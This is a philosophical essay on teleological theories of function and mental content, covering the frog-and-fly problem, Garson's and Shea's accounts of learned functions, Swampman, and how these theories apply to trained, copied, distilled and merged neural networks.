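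The learned cases also raise difficulties. Barry Loewer pointed out that conditioning stops when the animal dies, so the list of cues it has learned is then complete, and the state could mean that list after all. Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1 creates another difficulty. Learning can recruit a state for indicating C only if the state has been indicating C, and by his definition it has not if it sometimes occurred without C. A learner would have to avoid every mistake until the learning was over. A weaker notion of information would avoid this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Nicholas Shea requires only that one state change the probability of the other, so that P(C given R) differs from P(C).

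Even with a weaker notion, learning can leave the frog's problem unsolved. Garson and Papineau imagine a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. The rat learns to eat the red things. They observe that the state that now makes it eat represents edible things on Millikan's view and red things on Neander's. The rat's learning doesn't distinguish between the two, because the red things were also the edible things the whole time it was learning.

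### Selection for and selection of

Fodor turned this kind of case into a general objection. Suppose that every fly in the frog's surroundings is a small, dark, moving thing, and that every small, dark, moving thing there is a fly. Then snapping at one is as good for the frog as snapping at the other, and we can equally well say that selection favoured the frog's visual system for detecting flies or for detecting small, dark, moving things. If the signal's meaning depends on which description we choose, teleosemantics has not explained meaning in terms of natural facts alone.

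The usual reply starts from a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in 1984 and illustrated with a toy. A closed tube contains balls of several sizes and is divided by discs with holes, each disc having smaller holes than the one above. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, the green balls end up at the bottom. There was selection *of* green balls, since they got through, but selection *for* smallness only, since their size let them through and their colour had no effect.

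Selection for a property is thus causal, which is why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it favoured hearts for pumping and not for thumping. A perfect correlation between two properties therefore doesn't by itself prevent selection for only one of them. In Sober's toy, the green balls were always the small ones, yet the toy clearly sorted for smallness.

Counterfactuals make the difference vivid. Had someone painted the smallest balls red, they would still have reached the bottom, and a large green ball would have stayed at the top. We can ask the same sort of question about Fodor's flies. If the small dark things in the pond had been equally nourishing beetles, frogs would have done just as well by snapping at them, so being a fly, as such, apparently did no work. (Martínez disagrees. He thinks that the signal does represent flies, because belonging to a natural kind explains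 why being small, dark, moving and nutritious so often go together.)

The counterfactuals are much less helpful in choosing between food and small, dark, moving things. Selection would not have favoured the mechanism if the small dark things had not been food, because catching them would have fed no frogs. It also would not have favoured the mechanism if the food had been large, pale and still, because the frogs' eyes would have missed it. Both properties made a difference, because frogs got the food by responding to how it looked. If frog food had always been pale, frogs might have evolved eyes that responded to pale things, which suggests that selection was "really" following the food. But this concerns other eyes that frogs might have had, and it is not obvious that it tells us what the signals from their actual eyes mean.

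Experiments on living frogs can't settle the question either. Offering a frog a pellet that looks like food but isn't shows that the frog responds to appearance, which Millikan never denied. Paul Pietroski made a similar point against her using an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation makes some kimu able to detect red, which they enjoy, so each morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's new brain state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski objects that if you plant a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join them. Millikan accepts this result but replies that the property that causes a state need not be the property it represents. The flag experiment would show what causes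 the state, but not whether the state represents its cause.

Neander showed that the difficulty extends beyond signals. For example, an altered form of haemoglobin might spread among some antelopes because it increases their oxygen uptake, which lets them move to higher ground, where better pasture makes them healthier and more fertile. Selection would then have favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. Carolyn Price has claimed that each trait's function still has one correct description, and she offers principles for finding it. Berent Enç agreed that teleosemantics needs this claim to be true, but raised problems with her argument for it.

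Fodor later pressed his objection with pairs of properties that could not easily occur separately. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, and he assumes it to be a law of nature that every creature with a heart has a kidney. Hearts and kidneys do different things, so selection can favour a response to one without favouring a response to the other. Three sides and three angles are a harder case, because no counterfactual about a figure with only one of these features makes sense. But for the same reason, a state that represents one can never be true while a state that represents the other is false. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, distinguish the demand that contents be capable of truth from the demand that they be intensional, which roughly means that they can differ even when they apply to exactly the same things. Fodor's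 triangles raise a problem about the second demand, and do not prevent anyone from telling truth from error. A theory of error has trouble with cases where two properties could occur separately but did not do so during selection.

Suppose that properties F and G always occurred together while selection shaped a trait. If only F contributed to the trait's success, the function concerns F, although we may be unable to discover this if we cannot see how the sorting worked. If both contributed, because the trait secured one by responding to the other, the history alone does not determine whether the function concerns F, G or both. There may then be no further fact that settles the question, unless some additional principle, such as Millikan's or Neander's, is correct.

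### Living with indeterminacy

Bergman thinks that there is no such fact in the frog's case, and that this is not a problem for teleosemantics. He compares the frog's signal to a vague word. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but it clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair, and people communicate well with it. The signal likewise has a limited range of candidate meanings, from how the prey looks to what it does for the frog. "There is a pellet nearby" is not one of them, because snapping at pellets never helped any frog's ancestors.

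Bergman's positive argument is that the experts cannot agree even on what a correct theory should say about the frog, because two reasonable demands conflict. Meanings should make sense of what an animal does, which favours food, and they should reflect what the animal can tell apart, which favours small, dark, moving things. He suggests that each side has identified a real norm that the frog's history imposes on the signal, and that they disagree about which norm to call "content". He would let the signal have several contents. He also argues that human beliefs need not have several contents, because their role in inference can make their contents determinate.

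The argument from disagreement is suggestive but not conclusive, because experts can disagree about a question that has an answer. The comparison with vagueness is also imperfect, as Bergman admits. There are clear cases of baldness, but an animal's signal might never occur in circumstances where Millikan and Neander would both call it true. Still, he is right that indeterminacy between two or three candidates is very different from a theory on which a signal could mean anything. On his view, the frog that snaps at a pellet violates the norm about food but complies with the norm about small, dark, moving things, so whether it was mistaken depends on which norm we mean.

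## Extending selection from evolution to learning

Much of what people do with their brains has no evolutionary history, unlike the frog's signal. For example, neuroscientists credit certain areas of the temporal lobe with helping people to play Tetris, although skill at the game did not help their ancestors survive. Reading is another example. A region called the visual word form area is especially active in English speakers when they see words that follow English spelling rules, and neuroscientists tend to think that its function is to recognise written words. But as Garson (2012) points out in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, people have not been writing for long enough for natural selection to have shaped the area for reading, and literacy does not seem to increase fitness.

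Evolution shaped the ability to learn, and sometimes this settles what a learned state is for. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a baby who learns to recognise somebody's face. If evolution gave babies a mechanism for keeping track of people by their faces, what the baby has learned is for keeping track of that person. But classical conditioning, by which a dog comes to expect food when it hears a bell, works for a great many pairs of events. Its evolved function is at most to pick up useful regularities, so we can infer very little from it about what any particular association is for. A selected-effect theorist might hope to find this in the learning itself, provided that learning is a kind of selection.

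### Trial and error

A rat in a new cage may run, jump or pull a lever. If only pulling the lever produces food, the rat will pull it more often. Psychologists call this operant conditioning, and B. F. Skinner compared it to natural selection in the 1950s. The comparison appealed to several philosophers of function, including Millikan. The rat pulls the lever because earlier pulls brought food, much as animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood. So getting food seems to be the function of pulling the lever, even if no earlier rat had ever encountered a lever.

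The immune system works by trial and error too. The body shuffles genes to produce a vast number of different antibodies, each with a shape that fits some possible foreign substance. When an antibody meets a substance it fits, the body makes many more of that kind. The immunologist Niels Jerne proposed a theory of this sort in 1955. On the rival "instructionist" theories, an antibody starts out flexible and molds itself to the foreign substance. On both accounts the blood ends up with many antibodies that fit, but only on Jerne's were there others that did not fit and so failed to multiply.

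David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn tried to state what evolution, immunity and operant learning have in common. Their *A General Account of Selection* (2001) defines selection in terms of replication, variation and interaction with the environment. Things make copies that vary, and how the copies fare in the environment determines which of them make more copies in the next round.

It is doubtful whether the rat fits this definition. Millikan thinks that each pull of the lever is a copy of earlier pulls, but the rat may instead have a single lasting disposition to pull the lever, which remained after its dispositions to run and jump disappeared. The philosopher Justine Kingsbury raised a similar doubt in 2008. Suppose someone considers two hypotheses, accepts one and discards the other. The accepted hypothesis has persisted without reproducing. Kingsbury holds that anyone who calls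 a process selection must say what reproduces in it. Garson concludes instead that a thing can acquire a function without anything reproducing.

### Garson's generalized theory

On Garson's generalized selected-effects theory, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it either reproduce more than others in its population or outlast them. The reproduction condition comes from the older theory, so anything that had a function under that theory still has it. The other condition, which Garson calls differential retention, adds things that outlast their rivals because of what they do, without copying themselves.

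Garson's main example is the synapse, the junction at which one neuron passes signals to another. Synapses do not reproduce, but some survive at the expense of others. In a normal cat, about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex respond to either eye. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for their first few months, and found that most of these cells then responded only to the other eye. Disuse alone doesn't explain the loss, because kittens that grow up in complete darkness, using neither eye, keep roughly the normal proportion of cells that respond to both. The active eye's synapses must somehow displace the others, perhaps by taking up a limited supply of some substance that synapses need to survive. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information, because doing so led the brain to keep them.

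Garson and Papineau apply the idea to the rat that learns to eat red things. Suppose one of its neurons responds to red things, another responds to blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. Since only the red things are food, the brain keeps the first connection and eliminates the second. The first connection then has the function of making the rat eat, having been selected from a population of just two connections. Garson and Papineau suggest that the brain selects connections like this using dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release when a reward is unexpected and that may strengthen whichever synapses had just produced the rewarding behaviour.

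Garson argues that people accept the older theory because it meets the three demands on a theory of function, and that differential retention meets them equally well. A cell in the kitten's cortex has connections only from the good eye because those synapses carried visual information, so an effect of the synapses explains why they are there. The synapses also use energy, but that didn't help them survive, so it is not their function. A synapse that later stops working still has the history that gave it its function, so it can malfunction. If these are our reasons for thinking that natural selection confers functions, it is arbitrary to require copying as well.

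Garson admits that there could be some other reason to prefer the older theory. Perhaps biologists who speak of a trait's function sometimes mean only that it evolved by natural selection. But Wright, Millikan and Neander all defended their theories by appealing to at least one of the three demands, so the argument counts against them. A more serious worry is that the argument assigns functions too widely. Tim Lewens has argued that the same considerations would give functions to anything that survives some test better than its neighbours, and he concluded that there is no principled way to separate genuine functions from merely apparent ones.

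### Rocks on a beach

Kingsbury illustrates this worry with rocks. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones because their hardness slows erosion by the waves. If lasting longer because of a feature were enough to give that feature a function, the rocks' hardness would have a function, which is absurd.

Garson replies that the rocks are not a population. The members of a population must affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing, whether they compete or cooperate, and one rock's erosion does not affect another's. He contrasts the rocks with the muscles of a newborn rat. At birth several neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but within two weeks only one does, and when one synapse succeeds, all the others fail. The hundred leaking hoses in an earlier example are like the rocks. If mending one leak does not affect the others, the dangerous leaks have no function, even though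 they outlasted the harmless ones because of what they did.

This requirement also excludes some kinds of learning. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. No other connection has to grow weaker as a result. Garson holds that such strengthening can amplify a function but cannot create one. Without this restriction, he thinks, almost any activity that strengthens its own causes would have a function, including an epileptic seizure. But nobody knows how much of the brain's wiring results from selection and how much from the strengthening Hebb described, so on Garson's theory we often can't tell whether learning has given a connection a new function.

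Neander suggested a harder version of the objection. Suppose someone piles up the rocks, so that the waves make them rub together and the hard ones grind down the soft ones. The rocks now affect one another's survival. Garson answers with a measure called linkage, which he takes from Matthewson. Linkage is the number of pairs of items that affect each other, divided by the number of possible pairs. If ten rocks lie in a triangle, with four in the bottom row and one at the top, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. For synapses competing over a single muscle fibre, it is close to 1. We could require a linkage above, say, 0.5 for a group to count as a population, though Garson admits that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Or we could treat being a population as a matter of degree, and then hardness would have at most a very low degree of functionality.

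I doubt that linkage can separate synapses from rocks, because it depends on which group we measure. The top three rocks in Garson's pile all touch one another, so on their own they have a linkage of 1. Garson estimates a linkage of only about 0.08 for one whole region of the hippocampus, well below that of the pile, and replies that the relevant population there is much smaller, namely the synapses that compete for the same target. That is reasonable, but he then needs a reason for choosing the small group in the brain and the large group on the beach. Saying that the synapses compete for a single place and the rocks do not would make competition essential, whereas he allows populations whose members only cooperate.

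The requirement may also exclude too much. If two strains of bacteria grow in a test tube with unlimited food, the strain that divides faster becomes more common. Richard Lewontin treated this as a case of natural selection. But neither strain affects the other, so by Garson's standard they are not one population, and he accepts this as a drawback. Conversely, if a single overworked repairman looks after all the leaking hoses, each leak he stops to mend delays the mending of the others, so the leaks now form a population with high linkage. Whether a leak has a function would then depend on how many repairmen there are, which is hard to believe.

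Garson and Papineau also reply that selection among living things is often cumulative. One round of selection supplies the material for the next, and evolution built the eye in this way, whereas the waves sort the rocks only once. But they do not require cumulative selection for every function. Dark peppered moths spread around Manchester in the nineteenth century as soot blackened the city, apparently without cumulative selection, and most people would still say that the dark wings were for camouflage.

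Garson can point to his statement that the theory covers only biological functions. This excludes rocks and hoses, but only by stipulation, and it gives no guidance about other nonliving things.

### Can derived functions do the work?

Roloff argues that Millikan's derived proper functions already cover the new cases. A learned state gets its function from the mechanism that produced it, as a chameleon's new colour does. The mechanisms by which people form concepts plausibly function to produce a concept of whatever the person has just come across. Someone who hears about democracy for the first time then forms a concept whose function is to collect and store information about democracy, although none of her remote ancestors had such a concept. Synapses that survive competition get their functions in the same way, since natural selection presumably favoured this competition because it adapts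 animals to their surroundings.

Garson accepts that derived functions exist but finds Millikan's use of them roundabout, because she first denies synapses direct functions on the grounds that they don't reproduce, and then has to give them functions of another kind. Roloff answers that derived functions follow whenever a mechanism has the function of matching one thing to another, as the chameleon's pigment mechanism does, so they are not an extra device. Garson's own theory would need them too, because some things it covers will also have the function of matching something else. Roloff seems right, and Garson and Papineau themselves appeal to derived functions for classical conditioning, in which they find no selection among synapses.

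A better objection is that derived functions are hard to identify. The visual word form area might come from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating, or for tracking correlations of any kind, and Garson sees no obvious way to decide between them. This makes the theory less useful to neuroscientists, though it doesn't show that the area lacks a derived function.

Addiction is a test case for the two approaches. Normally a reward causes the release of dopamine, which strengthens the synapses that led to the reward. Amphetamines, alcohol and nicotine cause a large release of dopamine whether or not there was a reward. Garson and Papineau hold that the strengthened synapses acquire the function of making the person seek the drug, and that this cannot be a derived function because the drug has short-circuited the mechanism. Roloff replies that the mechanism need only have worked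 in roughly its Normal way. Even if he is right, the synapses' derived function may not be the one Garson and Papineau have in mind. If the mechanism is for securing food, sex and the like, then a synapse that makes someone seek nicotine arguably performs its retained function but fails at its derived one.

Roloff does not think this refutes Garson, since an item can have functions of both sorts. Roloff also acknowledges that derived functions are limited, because a mechanism can pass on a function only if it already has one. If a learner's mechanisms had no functions, nothing it learned would have a derived function.

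### Shea's task functions

Shea asks which functions help to explain behaviour in terms of representation, and does not analyse biological function in general. He is concerned with the outputs of whole systems, including the effects of what they do, whereas Garson ascribes functions to parts such as synapses.

Shea first requires that the outcome be robust. An output F is a robust outcome of a system if

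1. the system produces F in response to a range of different inputs, and
2. it produces F in a range of different relevant external conditions.

A monkey that can get hold of a grape from various positions, despite disturbances, meets both conditions. A ball that constantly shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it doesn't meet the first condition, because it shakes in the same way whatever happens.

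Shea's second requirement concerns why the system produces the outcome. He recognises three processes that can stabilise an output:

- **Natural selection**, when producing F contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems of that kind. Shea includes the selection of traits that spread by culture.
- **Persistence**, when producing F has helped an individual organism to stay alive. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line, but tumbles in a random new direction when it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical. This often takes it out of danger, so it is still there to tumble again.
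- **Learning with feedback**, when producing F has contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce F. A child claps, a parent smiles, and the child becomes more likely to clap. Making the parent smile is then a stabilised function of the child's behaviour, whatever its evolutionary history.

In each case the contribution must be systematic, so a lucky accident does not confer a function. Shea avoids a single general formula because Wright's covers too much, as Boorse showed. He counts only the persistence of organisms, which excludes Boorse's leaking hose. He takes the category of organism from biology without defining it.

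A task function is a robust outcome that one of these processes has stabilised or that somebody designed the system to produce. Design is listed separately because it need not involve any history of stabilisation. For example, we could build a robot that reaches a power source from anywhere in a building and uses the energy to blow itself up. It would do this robustly, but it would not survive to learn from it. Shea sets design aside when he asks where meaning originally comes from, because design depends on what a designer had in mind.

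One system can have task functions that conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a task function through learning, although pressing the lever does not help it survive or breed. Shea does not rank the sources of task functions, so he would not call the rat's learned function less real than its evolved ones, though he thinks representation explains most when the sources agree.

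Shea and Garson differ most over learning with feedback, because Shea's definition does not mention a population or rivals. Suppose the child came to clap more often because of the smiles. Garson's theory requires that other behaviours, or other synapses, lost out to the clapping and were related to it in the right way. Shea's requires only that the smiles had this effect on the clapping. On Shea's theory, the clapping has its function whether or not the alternatives make up a population, though one can usually find alternatives, since a child who claps more must do less of something else. Shea also does not require the earlier attempts to have succeeded. Someone learning to touch a small target on a screen can improve because of touches that landed close to it, and Shea counts these near misses as stabilising the outcome of hitting the target.

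Shea's theory does not require the learning mechanism to have an evolved function either. Even a system without ancestors would begin to acquire task functions once feedback had shaped its behaviour.

The table lists what each kind of function demands of the process behind it. Task functions have the further requirement of robustness.

| Kind of function | Variation | Rivals | Copying | Retention because of effects |
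|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proper function | Yes, among ancestors | Yes, but they need not affect one another | Yes | Yes, because of what ancestors did |
| Derived proper function | No | No | No | No, but the producer must already have a function |
| Generalized selected-effect function, through retention | Yes | Yes, in a population whose members affect one another's survival | No | Yes |
| Task function, through natural selection | Yes | Yes | Yes, by inheritance or culture | Yes |
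| Task function, through persistence | No | No | No | Yes, because the output kept the organism alive |
| Task function, through learning with feedback | No | No | No | Yes, because past outcomes strengthened the disposition |
| Task function, through design | No | No | No | No, but someone must have designed the system to produce the outcome |

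## Identical networks with different histories

If functions depend on history, two things can be exactly alike now and still have different functions. Such pairs are easy to build with neural networks. For example, an engineer might want a tiny network that outputs 1 if exactly one of two switches is on and 0 otherwise. Each input is 1 if its switch is on and 0 if it is off. One unit adds the two inputs. Another adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. Subtracting twice the second unit's result from the first's gives the output the engineer wants. If a disk error then changes the second unit's output weight from −2 to −1, the network also outputs 1 when both switches are on.

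A second engineer wants a network that detects whether *at least* one switch is on. She writes the weights by hand, and they happen to be identical to the damaged network's. Her network works perfectly. It is natural to say that only the first network is broken, although nobody could tell the two apart by examining them. If so, the difference must lie outside the weights, and philosophers disagree about whether it must lie in the networks' histories.

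### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and that it doesn't mean anything by the sounds it makes.

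Millikan had told nearly the same story in 1984, though she focused mainly on the replica's lack of an evolutionary past, while Davidson focused mainly on its lack of a personal one. Swampman has no ancestors, so on a selected-effect theory his organs have no functions. Millikan accepts this in *On Swampkinds* (1996). She holds that his organs work properly or improperly only relative to somebody's interests, so if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Many philosophers find this incredible. An informal survey reported in *Teleosemantics and Swampman* found that Swampman was the main reason the author's naturalistic colleagues had not adopted teleosemantics.

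Millikan defends her view by arguing that no science covers both Swampman and the rest of us unless it covers every other material object too. She defines a real kind as a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that we can learn about most of them by studying a few. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs get their genes from earlier frogs and selection removes most harmful changes. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, because they have exactly the same inner constitution. Davidson belongs to the kind made up of human beings too, but it doesn't follow that Swampman does.

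Shea points out that human beings are also physical objects. What we know about how people fall off cliffs would apply to Swampman too, so Millikan still has to explain why facts about meaning should apply to the historical kind and not the physical one. According to Millikan, Neander replies that biologists define species by descent and philosophers have no right to change the definition. This shows that Swampman isn't human, but not that his heart has no function.

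David Papineau replies, as Shea also reports, that teleosemantics is a discovery about what in fact unifies our everyday notion of representation. If swamp creatures were common, we would explain behaviour in some other way, but there are none. This reply is less secure for networks, because we can make them without training, as the second engineer did. If people made many such networks and wanted to explain them together with trained ones, Papineau's reasoning would favour a notion of representation that did not depend on training.

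Shea concedes less than Millikan does. He concludes that a swamp creature has no task functions when it first appears but acquires them soon after it begins to learn or to keep itself alive. In his example, an earthquake in an engineer's workshop happens to assemble a small machine. The machine always rolls to a certain point on the bench and stops. If a fault made it stop somewhere else, nothing about the machine would determine whether it had failed at its old task or succeeded at a new one. But if there is a power source at the original point and the machine has recharged there a few times, reaching that point helps to explain why it is still running, and stopping elsewhere is a failure.

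A language model that came about by chance might go much longer without a task function. Its weights stay fixed, so it learns nothing lasting from its answers, and Shea counts persistence as a source of functions only in organisms. The model would apparently get its first task function when somebody trained it further or co-opted it for some purpose, as one might use a glow-worm to switch on the heating at dusk.

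Shea's argument assumes that representation explains why behaviour succeeds or fails. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, objects that cognitive scientists want to know why behaviour departs from chance, whether or not it counts as a success. People who have been shown the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name furniture. This is neither a success nor a failure, but psychologists may still explain it by what the mind represents. Rupert has a good case about representation, but it doesn't carry over to malfunction, which requires a standard of failure.

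### Functions without a past

On several theories, Swampman's heart has a function from the start. On Christopher Boorse's account, as Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi summarise it in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)*, an item's function is the statistically normal contribution of items of its type to the goals of a goal-directed system. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that functions are effects that give an organism a propensity to succeed under natural selection. An organism can have this propensity before it has succeeded at anything, just as a glass can be fragile before it breaks.

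Shea has two objections to theories that base a trait's function on its future benefits. First, whether an effect will be beneficial depends heavily on circumstances, and with enough lucky accidents almost any effect could be. So either there are far too many functions, or we need to use history to decide which circumstances count. Second, future success cannot explain why a trait is there now.

On the organisational account, which Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno published in 2009, a part's function is its contribution to maintaining the organisation that the part itself depends on. The heart moves nutrients around the body, which keeps the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart. Swampman's heart would take part in this loop from its first beat.

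Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini's 2017 goal-contribution account is broader. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini describe functions on this account as regular contributions to an organism's survival, development, reproduction or helping of others. "Regular" excludes flukes. If a headache sends someone to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys his office, saving people from bombs does not become a function of headaches. Their main argument against selected-effect theories is that a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar seems to have a function immediately, before any selection for it.

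Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 1)*, reply that most mutations alter an existing trait, and the altered trait keeps its predecessors' function. If an ability came from nowhere, they say, it would be an accidental benefit, because there would be nothing the trait was supposed to do. They also use the argument against accounts that require a function to be a *regular* contribution. On such an account, it is unclear how the first trait of a new type could have a function. A pandemic of pneumonia would raise the same difficulty as the infection that blinded a whole species, because if nearly all lungs stopped supplying oxygen, they would no longer have that function and so could not be malfunctioning.

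Dong and Piccinini (2024), in *Rethinking Functions*, answer that a trait's function is how it contributes when it contributes at all. Hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, but those that contribute to reproduction nearly always do so by fertilising one. Lungs keep their function during the pandemic because any that helped would still do so by supplying oxygen. To decide what is regular enough, they suggest asking whether natural selection could act on the effect. Hundertmark responds that this makes functions depend on selection again. He also asks whether at least one item of the type must perform the function. If none has to, a womb might have the function of releasing eggs, since that would be useful if wombs could do it. If at least one must, a severe enough pandemic would still abolish the function of lungs. Dong and Piccinini could avoid this by counting lungs that worked before the pandemic,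 but functions would then depend on the past again.

None of these writers applies the theories to neural networks, so the verdicts below are inferred from what they say about organisms and artefacts. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model. On selected-effect theories, this model would have no function before someone adopted it. On Boorse's theory, it could have one if it belonged to a type whose members normally contribute to their users' goals. Bigelow and Pargetter's theory concerns organisms that reproduce, but the randomly generated model would be just as likely as the trained one to make people want copies of it.

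The organisational account, which ties functions to self-maintenance, attributes the fewest functions to the twins. A model's weights stay in their file whether its answers are good or bad, so the model does not maintain itself, and neither twin would have functions of its own. A twin might still have a function as part of a company that pays for the model's servers with revenue from the model.

The goal-contribution account gives the clearest answer, because Dong and Piccinini explicitly include artefacts that people create by accident. If the chance model regularly serves its users' goals, serving them is its function, and its twin has the same function if their users want the same things. But two copies of one model could have different functions if a teacher used one and a fraudster the other. So this account can also treat the two switch networks differently if their users want to know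 different things. It has more difficulty with a new network that has never worked, because that network has never contributed to a goal.

### Copies, students and mergers

No network will ever match a trained one by chance, but people can produce networks with unusual histories in other ways. The discussion of these cases provisionally assumes that training can confer functions.

When a company runs a model on a thousand servers, each holds a copy of the same weights, and this copying is reproduction in Millikan's sense. If training gave the original a direct proper function, the copies plausibly inherit it, and a copy damaged by a disk error can malfunction. Copying could also confer a function by itself. If the company makes more copies because earlier ones answered questions well, and abandons rival models that did not, the later copies exist because of what the earlier ones did. On the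 modern-history theory, this function could change without any change in the weights. If a company first copied a model for its translations and later only for its computer code, translating would stop being its function. The goal-contribution account would probably imply the same, but only because the users had stopped wanting translations.

An engineer can set weights by hand to match a trained network in two ways. He can read the trained weights and type them in. This is copying, so the result has whatever functions an electronic copy would have, even though nobody trained it. Or he can work out the same weights from the task, as the second engineer did, although nobody could do this for a language model. A network made this way does not descend from the trained one, and its function derives from the engineer's intention. Under the modern-history theory, it would gain a selected-effect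 function only after people had kept or copied it for what it did. The goal-contribution account does not distinguish the two methods.

In distillation, developers train a new network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may be much smaller, and its weights need not resemble the teacher's, but its behaviour reproduces the teacher's in Millikan's sense. The student's behaviour could therefore inherit functions from the teacher's behaviour, but its parts could not inherit functions from the teacher's parts. A part might still have what Hundertmark and colleagues call a blueprint function, meaning what it would contribute if the whole system were fully functional and in its natural environment. Past selection determines what "fully functional" means, but the part itself need not have been selected.

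Like the chameleon's skin, the student has a derived function, which is to give whatever answer the teacher would give. If the teacher invents a meaning for "PGGB" and the student repeats it, the student has performed this function perfectly. If its makers also meant it to give true answers, it has failed at a second function. On the modern-history theory, matching the teacher is at first the stronger candidate for the student's function, because distillation favoured exactly that, though this could change once people began to keep and copy the student for other reasons. On the goal-contribution account, all that matters is whether the student's answers regularly help its users, and an invented meaning for an acronym helps hardly anyone.

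Merging two models is a stranger case. Developers can do it by averaging each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other. Where the weights agree, averaging copies them. Where they differ, both models affect the result, but it may resemble neither. For example, the undamaged switch network and a version with its two units in the opposite order both correctly detect whether exactly one switch is on. Averaging their weights produces a network that outputs 0 with both switches off, −0.5 with one on and −1.5 with both on, which is useless for that task.

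If the developer meant the merged network to do what its parents did, then it has a derived function that it cannot perform, so it is malfunctioning. It is doubtful that it also inherits a *direct* function from them. It comes from two working networks by a process that depends on both, but so little of their arrangement survives that it resembles the shapeless lump of muscle that is hard to classify on Millikan's theory. The same doubt about descent arises on the modern-history theory, and without descent the network has no recent history of selection to give it a function. On the goal-contribution account, a merged network that has never helped anyone has no function unless we classify it with its parents. Merged models that work well are easier cases, since they can have functions on all three theories once people start copying them for what they do.

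The last case is a capacity that a model has stopped using. Suppose a model learns French during pre-training, and a company then fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions in English. It can still speak French, but nobody asks it to. If pre-training gave this capacity a function, the function could persist under Millikan's theory, because the capacity exists as a result of what earlier versions of the model did. The modern-history theory was designed for unused traits such as the emu's wings, but it does not clearly settle this case. Griffiths measured recency by how long a useless trait takes to degenerate. An unused wing degenerates because harmful mutations accumulate. Further training may damage unused French in a similar way, but a stored model does not degenerate, so by Griffiths's test its French might never lose its function if nobody trains it again. Under Schwartz's appeal to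 continued usefulness, the function would lapse if French were no use to anyone. Present-effects theories imply that the French has no function for these customers, though it could gain one as soon as a customer started writing in French.

### What duplicates can show

Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, argues that philosophers gain little by using Swampman as a counterexample to teleosemantics, because they would first have to establish that he has representations, which is the point in dispute. Richmond proposes instead to use Swampman to test whether scientific explanation suffers when history is removed. Biologists similarly show toads cardboard worms to learn which features of real prey matter to them, without supposing that cardboard is prey.

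Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both laboratories would use the same methods and explain equally well how their subject remembers things or finds his way around. Richmond argues that if these explanations work just as well without a history of selection, they never depended on one, and we should not define representation by it. He limits this conclusion to explanations of what a system can do, and grants that selection matters to how organisms came to have their brains.

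One could actually run this experiment with networks. If two laboratories each received one of the two switch networks, both would report that the output is 1 when at least one switch is on, and their accounts of how the units produce that output would be equally good. But neither laboratory could tell whether it had the broken network without knowing where the network came from or what somebody wants it for. Richmond may well be right that history adds nothing to an explanation of what a network can do, but such an explanation does not establish whether the network is malfunctioning.

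The switch networks do not prove that functions are historical, because the first engineer's intention, her network's past and her present wishes all support the verdict that her network is broken. To separate these factors, we have to vary them one at a time. Suppose she decides she would rather know whether at least one switch is on. A goal-contribution theorist must apparently say that changing her mind has repaired the network, while a selected-effect theorist must say that it is still malfunctioning, although it now does exactly what everyone wants.

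Both consequences are a little odd, and people will disagree about which is odder. Our intuitions about functions cannot settle which theory is right, because they come from objects like hearts and can openers, which nobody can duplicate exactly or repair by changing their mind. Imagining a duplicate also cannot establish that a trained network has a history of selection, because that depends on what gradient descent does to the weights.

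## Gradient descent and selection compared step by step

A simple example is a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, which outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 0. In the only training case, both inputs and the correct output are 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1.

The untrained model outputs 0, so its error is 1 and its loss is 0.5. Raising either weight slightly would lower the loss at a rate equal to the error, so gradient descent adds 0.1 × 1 to each. With both weights at 0.1, the model outputs 0.2 and its error is 0.8, so the next step adds 0.08 to each. Every step removes a fifth of the remaining error. Both weights approach 0.5, where the output is correct and the slope of the loss is zero.

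The program replaced the weights 0 and 0 with 0.1 and 0.1 because it calculated from the slope that the new weights would do better. It didn't test them first, and nobody made a variant of this model and discarded it. The calculation is reliable only for small steps. With a step size of 1.1, both weights jump to 1.1, the output overshoots to 2.2 and the loss rises to 0.72. Plain gradient descent keeps these worse weights, and the next step raises the loss further.

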